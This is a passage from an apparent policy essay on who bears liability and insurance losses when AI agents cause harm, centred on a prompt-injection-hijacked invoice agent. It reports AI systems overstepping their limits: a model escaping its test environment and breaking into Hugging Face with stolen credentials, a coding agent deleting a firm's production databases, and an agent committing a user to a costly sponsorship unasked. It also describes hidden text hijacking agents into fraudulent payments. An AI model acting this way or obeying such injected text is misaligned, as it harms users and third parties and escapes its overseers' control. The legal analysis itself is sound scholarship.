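For payment fraud, a bigger obstacle is that negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. With narrow exceptions, it imposes no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan explains the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The court feared unlimited liability,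 since one bad audit can mislead any number of investors. Courts today might have the same fear about a vulnerable agent that thousands of companies use.

A supplier left unpaid after an agent is hijacked is in much the same position as the lender. Its loss is purely financial, and the law rarely compensates that kind of loss. If the agent had instead switched off a cold store and spoiled the supplier's food, the supplier could claim for damaged property. The supplier has at least suffered a loss, unlike the owners of hackable cars and computer processors who have sued before any attack reached them.

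The company that bought the agent has a contract with the agent's maker, and when a product causes a buyer only financial loss, courts usually limit the buyer to the remedies in that contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude liability for indirect losses and limit the rest to the fees paid over the past year. If the company pays $12,000 a year for the agent, such a limit leaves at least $28,000 of its loss uncovered. American courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, though many refuse in cases of fraud or gross negligence. The terms do not bind the supplier, which never signed them, but the rule on financial loss bars the supplier's claim anyway. A careless maker may therefore face no claim worth bringing.

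New York's highest court has shown some willingness to relax the rule. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), it let a negligence claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. A claimant could argue that a firm that has read its agent's attack rates is in a similar position.

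### Proving carelessness

The claimant must prove both that the firm was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss, while the firm holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to prove carelessness. Courts decide whether people were negligent without understanding how brains work, and they can judge an AI firm by its policies, testing and decisions without tracing a model's calculations. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose using a system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the humans behind it met the standard of care. For the invoice agent, the default settings and permission records would matter more than how the model works.

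Under the usual rule, a claimant must show that the missing safeguard probably caused the loss. In the earlier example, confirming payments cut the chance of a hijacking from 2% to 0.4%, so it would have prevented about four in five of the hijackings that happen without it. The missing check therefore probably caused the loss, and the claimant can recover the full $3 million. A filter that cut the chance only to 1.2% would have prevented two in five, so its absence probably did not cause the loss and the claimant recovers nothing. A maker could leave out many such filters, each worth its cost, without ever paying damages for leaving them out.

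*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a possible recovery, some courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. For the missing filter, the award would be 40% of $3 million, or $1.2 million. Claimants could also rely on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that if conduct is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it.

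### What reformers would change

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that spells out what careful design means. An agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. It would also have to show its sources and uncertainty when giving advice that people may rely on, and check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer would keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and actions. If those records were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the case of the firm responsible for keeping them.

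In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The approval rule would have made the agent ask him first, just as it would have made the invoice agent ask before sending $40,000 to a new account. A user could waive approvals, and an informed and specific waiver might reduce what the user could recover, but a general "act autonomously" setting would not excuse every legally serious act.

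The standard is easier to apply than a general duty, since a court can check whether an approval step exists, but it is less clear that the standard suits hijacked agents. None of Yao's four cases involves a hostile outsider, and the proposal divides harms according to whether the agent was still pursuing the user's goal. If hidden text made an agent that pays suppliers send a fraudulent payment, the payment would look like part of its job, so the ordinary questions about who controlled the agent's methods would apply. If the same text made the agent email the company's files to a stranger, the agent would have abandoned its job, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The developer's liability would therefore depend on how closely the attacker had imitated the user's task. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard on real outcomes, and that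 users may start approving everything by habit.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes smaller changes. It would place most of the responsibility on developers, because they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and hold users responsible for risks they understood and took anyway. It also distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from those whom somebody else exposed to it, such as a patient who does not know that a hospital is using one. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which brings strict liability. A developer that had left well-known injection attacks out of its training data would then be liable without further proof of carelessness. The change would do little for the victim of a new attack on a well-trained model. Developers can train a model to resist hijacking, but deployers can sometimes prevent it at lower cost,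 because only the deployer knows which bank accounts the agent can reach.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and fill two gaps in it. Developers would owe a duty, covering financial loss, to take care that their agents do not do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a human did it. And when a model plainly malfunctions, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. Both changes are better suited to cases where an agent deceives someone than to cases where a thief deceives the agent. A clerk who is tricked into paying a forged invoice has not committed a crime. A company that lost money this way could argue that its agent had violated a clear expectation of safety, which Ramakrishnan offers as another definition of malfunction, but the developer would reply that it had published how often such attacks succeed.

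Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives to a firm facing damages larger than its assets. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column shows the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer could expect to pay if it were always liable, with damages capped at its $5 billion.

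| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

A firm that is always liable will choose the basic programme. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm will choose that one instead, because it would spend $50 million and owe no damages. However, the comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. If courts insisted on it, the firm would do better to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A small agent maker would have the same incentive if one attack could hit all its customers at once.

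### Whether lawsuits uncover risks or bury them

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that liability of any kind may lead a self-interested developer to avoid investigating dangers. An investigation creates evidence that a danger exists and that the developer knew about it. Claimants can use that evidence to prove their case and to seek punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a product causes harm is at least as costly to a firm that must pay regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts should make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

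Sharkey expects lawsuits to do more good. Drug makers know more about their products than regulators do, and lawsuits have uncovered hazards that appeared only after a drug reached the market. The fear of being sued also gives a manufacturer reason to keep testing. The two accounts partly concern different stages, because a lawsuit can force a firm to hand over test results only if it ran the tests. An agent maker that never measured its attack rate has no results to hand over. Under a duty of care, courts could treat the failure to measure as careless in itself, which would remove much of the advantage of not knowing.

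Public evidence does not show which effect is stronger for prompt injection. Anthropic publishes detailed attack rates even though claimants could quote them in court. The developers of most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results, possibly because they feared lawsuits, wanted to protect commercial secrets or had not run tests.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

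In autumn 2026 the Trump administration made existing liability law central to its approach to AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks argued that existing law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent refused to shield AI companies from liability, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Sacks wanted product liability instead of government approval. Europe had already chosen stricter product liability rules, due to start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the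 penalty for failing to do so.

The debate followed a series of break-ins by AI models during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions. No outsider had hijacked these models, so the developers could not blame an attacker. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that responsibility would depend on what the companies knew and which guardrails they had, and compared the problem to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked. Both factors bear on whether a company took reasonable care, and they also apply when an agent is hijacked.

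Existing law may be too uncertain to support the policy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. Eastland found few precedents on who should pay or how careful developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

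Under negligence law, the developer and the deployer can each be liable for their own omissions. A jury could blame the maker of the invoice agent for leaving out a check on changed accounts, and the company for letting the agent pay any sum. But scholars disagree about when the deployer should be liable. Yao argues that a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent is generally not responsible for how the work is done, like someone who hires an independent contractor. Herbosch would hold users responsible once they understand the risk. Those users would include a company that had read the attack rates and still connected the agent to its bank account.

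Legislators have so far dealt with parts of the problem. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim merely by saying that the system acted autonomously, but the maker of the invoice agent could still blame the thief. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this duty. The duty would protect the company that runs the invoice agent, but not necessarily the supplier waiting to be paid.

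## The case for liability without fault

Under a duty of care, victims bear the losses from attacks that succeed even though the seller took every precaution worth its cost. Supporters of strict liability would make the seller pay for these losses even if it did nothing wrong. They argue that the seller knows the product best, sets its price, and can improve it for every customer at once.

In the earlier calculation, having an employee confirm payments cut the company's yearly chance of a $3 million hijacking from 2% to 0.4%, leaving an expected loss of $12,000 a year. A third of that would fall on the company and the rest on its suppliers. Suppose the company and the agent's maker have done everything a court would require. The table shows how strict liability would change who bears the $12,000, assuming that it covers every kind of loss and the maker passes on its full cost.

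| | Company | Suppliers | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, before the maker raises its price | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Strict liability, after the maker raises its price | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |

The company pays $8,000 more than it would under negligence, which is the loss its agent used to impose on suppliers. If the agent was worth only $5,000 a year to the company after all its own costs, the company will stop using it. Under negligence, it would have kept using the agent at its suppliers' expense.

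In economic theory, both rules lead firms to take the same precautions if courts can identify every precaution worth its cost, but real courts cannot. Suppose the maker finds a training method that costs $1,500 a year per customer and cuts the chance of a hijacking from 0.4% to 0.3%. It would prevent $3,000 of expected loss, but no claimant would know to demand it, and the customer would pay at most $1,000 for it because suppliers get the other $2,000 of the benefit. A maker that is liable only for carelessness has no reason to adopt the method, while a maker that pays for every hijacking comes out $1,500 ahead. The same goes for the weak filter whose absence would not support an ordinary negligence claim. It would cut the chance from 2% to 1.2%, which would save $24,000 a year per customer for a maker that paid for every hijacking.

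### The EU Product Liability Directive

No product liability law goes as far as that table assumes. The closest large-scale example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring them under the new ones. A maker that gives an existing email agent the power to make payments could therefore create what the law treats as a new product.

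The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use through the cloud, so the question that *Garcia* left open in the United States hardly arises in Europe. A firm that builds an agent, even for its own use, is its manufacturer, and so is a firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. The developer of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a component. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects.

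The invoice company could not use these rules, because only natural persons can claim. Suppose instead that a homeowner lets an agent manage her email and heating. While she is away in January, hidden text in an email makes the agent turn the heating off, and the pipes freeze and burst.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would require her to prove that the agent was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its connections with other products, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The recitals, which form the directive's explanatory preamble, add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective and that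 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Whether exposure to prompt injection is itself a defect remains open. The homeowner could argue that the public is entitled to expect that a stranger's email cannot switch off their heating. The maker could answer that security agencies have told the public that no current model resists every attack, so nobody is entitled to expect immunity. Both sides can cite the recitals, which describe a defective product as one whose vulnerability makes it "less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect", implying that some vulnerabilities do not. If courts decide that people must expect a certain rate of successful attacks, victims will still bear the losses from those attacks, much as they do under negligence. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will settle when software faults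 lead to compensation.

### Proof and the attacker's part

The directive makes defects easier to prove. Once the homeowner has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it in a form she can understand. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or that it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. If the defect typically causes such damage, the court presumes the causal link as well.

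If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The maker may rebut any presumption of defect or causation.

Under Article 13, a firm whose defective product contributed to the damage is no less liable because a third party's act also contributed, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The homeowner, unlike some American victims, could therefore recover her whole loss from the maker, unless she had contributed to it herself, for example by neglecting to install a security update. The maker cannot use its terms of sale to exclude or cap what it owes her.

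### A defence for hazards nobody could discover

Under the development risk defence, a maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the maker's own ignorance is no excuse.

The European defence is close to the reverse of comment k, which covers known but unavoidable dangers. It protects sellers from liability only for dangers that nobody could have discovered, so a maker could not rely on it by arguing that nobody knew how to cure a known weakness. The NCSC and OpenAI both described prompt injection publicly in December 2025, a year before the new rules apply.

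If the defect is that strangers' text can control the heating, the maker knew about it before anyone wrote the email. The maker might still argue that the wording of this attack was new, but that argument would be stronger if the defect were a single unusual bug.

Manufacturers can normally also escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot do this if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. With EchoLeak, customers had to wait for Microsoft's repair. If a comparable flaw in a home agent caused covered damage during such a wait, the maker could not escape liability on this ground.

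### Stolen money and leaked secrets

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears.

If the homeowner's agent deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them, though she may have no loss if she kept a free backup. If it published them, she would have no claim under the directive, because a leak does not destroy data. She might have one under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. If the agent emptied her bank account, the directive would not cover the loss either, because it would be purely financial. The directive does cover financial losses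 that follow from covered damage, such as lost wages after an injury.

This is a large gap, because the most obvious uses of a hijacked agent are to steal money and secrets. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. In the invoice case, neither the company nor the supplier could use the directive to claim for the missing $40,000 or the leaked price list. They would have to rely on contracts, negligence or other national law.

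The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left. Lawmakers disagree about reviving separate rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who said faulty AI is no more innovative than an exploding phone charger.

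### National laws

The EU's product liability directive binds private firms only through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national law, which courts will try to interpret in line with the directive.

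National laws must mostly match the directive, but states may drop the development risk defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had proposed a lower threshold for the presumptions that help claimants in complex cases. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

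### Malfunctions in American law

The American argument for liability without fault predates software. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and California's highest court let her recover damages by inferring that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the bottler should be liable even without negligence. He wrote that the bottler could guard against such accidents better than the public could, and could spread the cost of injuries among its customers. Many states later adopted a similar approach based on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

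Courts still allow claimants to prove a defect from the malfunction itself if the product failed in a way that ordinarily indicates a defect and other causes are unlikely. An agent that pays a stranger $40,000 seems to have malfunctioned, but a malfunction is hard to define when a safeguard works only most of the time. Under the Third Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Brakes that stop a car within the specified distance meet their design even if the car hits a wall. A filter designed to "block hidden instructions" arguably departs from its design whenever one gets through. Its maker would then be strictly liable for every miss. If a rival sold its agent without a filter, the claimant would have no such malfunction to point to and would have to argue that the rival's design was bad, which is harder.

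A court could avoid that result by asking whether the agent was more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect. But under that test, a warning can reduce what the seller owes. A buyer who has read that one attack in 200 succeeds can hardly expect every attack to fail, so the seller might pay only when the product performed worse than disclosed. European law is stricter on this point. The American test also suits outside victims poorly, since a victim such as a supplier has no expectations about an agent it has never heard of.

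### Dynamite, tigers and AI

Another American doctrine does not require a defect. People who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour hit by rubble from blasting and another bitten by a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development similarly.

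Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is mainly about disasters so large that no developer could pay for them afterwards. Ordinary damages would then deter too little, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February, Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages aimed at uninsurable risks. He also accepts in the paper that liability after the event has limits and needs other policies alongside it.

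The doctrine suits prompt injection in one respect, because it applies to dangers that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. But it fits the invoice case badly. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, quotes the requirement of a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm", and stealing $40,000 causes no physical harm. The activity must also be uncommon, and agents that pay bills are becoming ordinary office software. The doctrine would better fit an agent that reads outside email and can open valves at a chemical plant. Even then, a court might regard running the plant as the dangerous activity and hold the operator liable instead of the developer.

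### A tax on useful products

Critics object that strict liability penalises useful products for being imperfect. Suppose that a human clerk, even with the same payment checks, has a 0.8% chance each year of falling for a forged invoice, twice the agent's. The clerk's expected loss is $24,000, of which $8,000 falls on the company and $16,000 on suppliers. If the law makes only the agent's maker liable without fault, the agent adds $12,000 to the company's costs and the clerk only $8,000. Other things being equal, the company would keep the clerk, even though the clerk's expected loss is twice the agent's.

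Defenders of strict liability can reply that it does not create the $12,000 loss, and that the company gets its own $4,000 share back in compensation. This answers the complaint about price, but the distortion remains unless the law also makes companies pay their suppliers for such losses when they use a clerk. Anyone proposing strict liability for agents alone has to show that agents are more dangerous than what they replace, or that the distortion is small.

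The objection is stronger when an agent benefits people who do not pay for it. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes, but can charge for only part of the good, may release too little. Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, also considers these external benefits in assessing liability for misuse. The objection is weaker for an agent that pays a company's bills, because it mostly benefits that company, which can pay for it. An agent that helps a charity find errors in medical research may mostly benefit strangers.

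Strict liability also costs money to administer. Courts no longer have to decide what care was reasonable, but more victims have a claim, and someone has to check each claim. A dishonest company could arrange for a friend to send it an invoice containing a prompt injection, then demand $40,000 from the agent's maker. Makers would need reliable logs and the right to investigate claims.

### Large makers and small ones

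Strict liability is also harder on small makers, even when their agents are equally safe. Suppose each customer has a 0.4% chance of a hijacking each year, and each hijacking costs $3 million. A maker with 1,000 customers can expect about four a year, costing $12 million, and can build that into its price. A maker with 20 customers has the same average annual cost of $12,000 per customer, but it can expect a hijacking only once every twelve or thirteen years, and a single $3 million claim might bankrupt it.

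The European directive gives small makers limited help. When a larger firm uses a small firm's software as a component, the two can agree that the larger firm will not seek repayment from the small one after compensating a victim. The victim can still sue the small firm, and no contract can limit its liability to the victim. The directive also lets states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers.

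A small maker may instead fear liability too little, since it too can lose only what it has. Insurance can help with both problems by turning a rare large loss into a regular premium. Insurance works less well if a single attack hits every customer at once, because the large maker then loses its advantage too.

### Careless deployers

If the company that runs the agent switches off payment confirmation, the agent's yearly chance of being hijacked returns to 2%, and the maker's expected bill rises from $12,000 to $60,000. A maker that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones must charge them all the same price, so the careful ones subsidise the rest.

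The maker can protect itself by keeping confirmation permanently on or by charging more to customers who disable it. A court can also reduce the award if the victim was careless. Under the directive, a homeowner who had switched off a confirmation step for her heating might lose part of her claim.

If the deployer and the victim are different people, the main remedy is contribution, which lets a party that has paid the victim recover a share from another party responsible for the same loss. Suppose a landlord's agent controls the heating, the landlord has disabled its confirmation step, and burst pipes ruin €10,000 of a tenant's belongings. If the agent was defective, the tenant can recover the full €10,000 from its maker, because the landlord's carelessness does not reduce the maker's liability to the tenant. If national law allows it, the maker can then sue the landlord, and would recover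 €6,000 if the court found the landlord 60% responsible.

The agent's maker and the model's developer can share the loss in a similar way. If the model was a defective component that made the agent defective, the tenant can claim the whole loss from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. It might argue that the maker should never have let an agent that reads strangers' email control the heating without anyone's approval.

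Contribution means the tenant does not have to work out who was most to blame. The firms, which have the logs and contracts, settle that among themselves. Contribution also moves the risk of insolvency from the tenant to the firms. If the landlord has no money, the maker bears the €6,000, even though the landlord switched off the check.

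## The case for letting insurers set the terms

A small agent maker that fears one ruinous claim can pay an insurer to take the risk, and so can a company that fears losing $40,000 to hidden text. Supporters of control through insurance also want insurers to use the terms of their policies to decide how firms build and run agents.

An insurer loses money when a stranger hijacks an agent it covers, but an official who approves a dangerous agent does not. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers also gain from making customers safer, because lower risks mean cheaper premiums, more buyers and fewer claims. Insurers can revise their terms at each renewal, usually once a year, while a statute may take several years to pass. They can also treat two users of the same model differently. An insurer can refuse a company whose agent may pay any account unattended, or charge it more, and give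 a discount to one whose staff phone the supplier before a payment is made.

Insurers have set safety terms before. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which had brought new fire hazards. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling claims records to learn what was injuring patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout has a commercial interest in the argument because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

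### From the application form to the claim

A company that wants to insure its invoice agent would first answer questions about which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can pay and who approves a change of bank details. CyberCube's *H1 2026 Global Threat Briefing* (2026) offers insurers similar criteria for permissions, approval gates and activity monitoring. Applicants often answer such forms wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to require audits and simulated attacks as well. The test results would help set the premium, because past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes within months. The policy could also require the company to keep its safeguards on and preserve its logs. After a loss, investigators would use the logs to work out what happened, and the insurer would revise its questions based on their findings.

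The earlier figures show how the premium could change behaviour. A hijacking costs the company $1 million and its suppliers $2 million, and having an employee confirm payments cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 0.4%. Suppose the insurer charges the expected loss plus 30% for expenses and profit.

| What the policy covers | Premium without confirmation | Premium with confirmation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
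| The company's loss and its liability to suppliers | $78,000 | $15,600 | $62,400 |
| The company's loss only | $26,000 | $5,200 | $20,800 |

The discount covers the $40,000 annual cost of confirmation only if the company is liable for its suppliers' losses. If the suppliers have no legal claim, the insurer will never have to pay for those losses and has no reason to charge for them. Insurance therefore encourages companies to prevent losses to others only where the law makes them liable.

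An insurer could still refuse to cover any agent that lacks confirmation, but a competitor might not require it. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents, describes a new policy from Testudo, a specialist in AI risks. One of the policy's attractions was that customers would not face invasive, time-consuming audits.

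### What insurers exclude

Most existing insurance cover for AI agents is accidental. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI and so may cover it by default. Insurers can replace silent cover with an exclusion, which removes a risk from the policy, or with affirmative cover, which expressly insures it.

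Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. It described them to Insurance Journal for the article *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Form | Type of policy | What it removes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
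| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system able "to create content or responses", which is broad enough to include an agent. The forms make no difference to the stolen $40,000, because general liability policies do not ordinarily cover purely financial losses. They would matter if a hijacked agent switched off a cold store and ruined a customer's food. CG 40 47 could leave the store's operator without cover for the customer's claim, and CG 35 08 could leave the agent's maker without it too.

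The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions cover, which pays when a firm's professional mistakes harm a client. The exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, objects that a firm could lose cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was involved. Courts may not apply the exclusion that broadly. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for policyholders, notes that they read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover.

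More than 60 American insurers applied to regulators in 2026 to use AI exclusions, and Allen reports that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% for filings made between January and April, but a rejection rate below 1%. Undecided filings probably explain most of the difference between the two approval rates. Neither rate shows how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can get a form approved and never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By then Verisk was drafting further exclusions for agents.

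Insurers that sell cyber policies, which cover losses such as data theft and ransomware, have mostly taken a different course. Executives and analysts told Reuters in August that these insurers were mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The report lists QBE and Beazley among insurers reviewing their policies, but their statements suggest they are not cutting cover. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said that losses from a conventional cyber incident remain covered when AI is involved. Beazley said it was developing new cover, though neither insurer promised to pay for everything an agent might do. Allen adds that Beazley requires applicants to answer questions about how they govern AI, which restricts who can buy a policy but does not exclude AI from it.

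Affirmative cover can also be smaller than it looks because policies may contain sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss. In an example from *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. That would more than cover the forged invoice but leave $2.5 million of a $3 million hijacking unpaid.

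### An attacker but no break-in

Cyber insurance policies usually cover a loss only if it results from a security event, such as an intrusion into a server or an employee's theft of data, so they may not cover an agent's own mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Nobody had attacked the company, and the agent had used a valid access token. Salangsang doubts that policies written with intruders in mind would cover such a loss.

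The invoice case fits better because a criminal planted the text to steal money. Some cyber insurers have expressly extended their fraudulent-transfer cover to instructions sent through deepfakes, so they are evidently willing to insure against new kinds of deception. But the criminal never entered the company's network, and the agent used access the company had deliberately given it. An insurer whose policy requires unauthorised access could argue that there was none. The company would reply that it had authorised payments only to suppliers.

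If an insurance policy defines "user" as only an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an AI agent does. Allen reports that after AI models broke into several companies during tests this summer, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised firms to check how their policies define the word.

### The invoice agent, policy by policy

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, but warns that when insurers narrow each policy separately, a loss can end up covered by none of them. Cover for the forged invoice depends largely on who holds which policy.

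| Policy | Holder | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, or fund-transfer fraud | Company | The closest match for the $40,000, unless the wording requires the thief to have deceived an employee |
| Cyber | Company | Uncertain for the money, better for a leak of the supplier's price list |
| General liability | Company | Nothing, with or without Verisk's exclusions |
| Technology errors and omissions | Maker | Whatever the maker owes the company, unless an AI exclusion applies |
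| Specialist AI | Company or maker | Depends on what triggers payment |

The closest match is crime cover, a separate policy needed for lost financial assets, which Allen says most enterprises do not carry. The maker's policy may also be worth little to the company if the contract limits the maker's liability to the $12,000 annual fee. The company's insurer will pay a supplier whose secrets leak only if the supplier has a claim against the company.

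Specialist policies differ in what they insure. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a system's performance falls below an agreed target. If the target is to process 99.5% of invoices correctly, an agent that handles 10,000 invoices and makes only one mistake, paying a forged invoice for $40,000, has met it, and the insurer owes nothing. Testudo's policy covers claims by outsiders over negligent errors in AI output, so it would not replace money stolen from the insured company. An endorsement from AXA XL covers some AI risks for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for firms that use somebody else's. Cover may therefore be hardest to buy for companies that rent an agent, which may also need it most. The highest limits Allen found were $25 million at Armilla AI and $50 million at AIUC.

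### What AIUC-1 certifies

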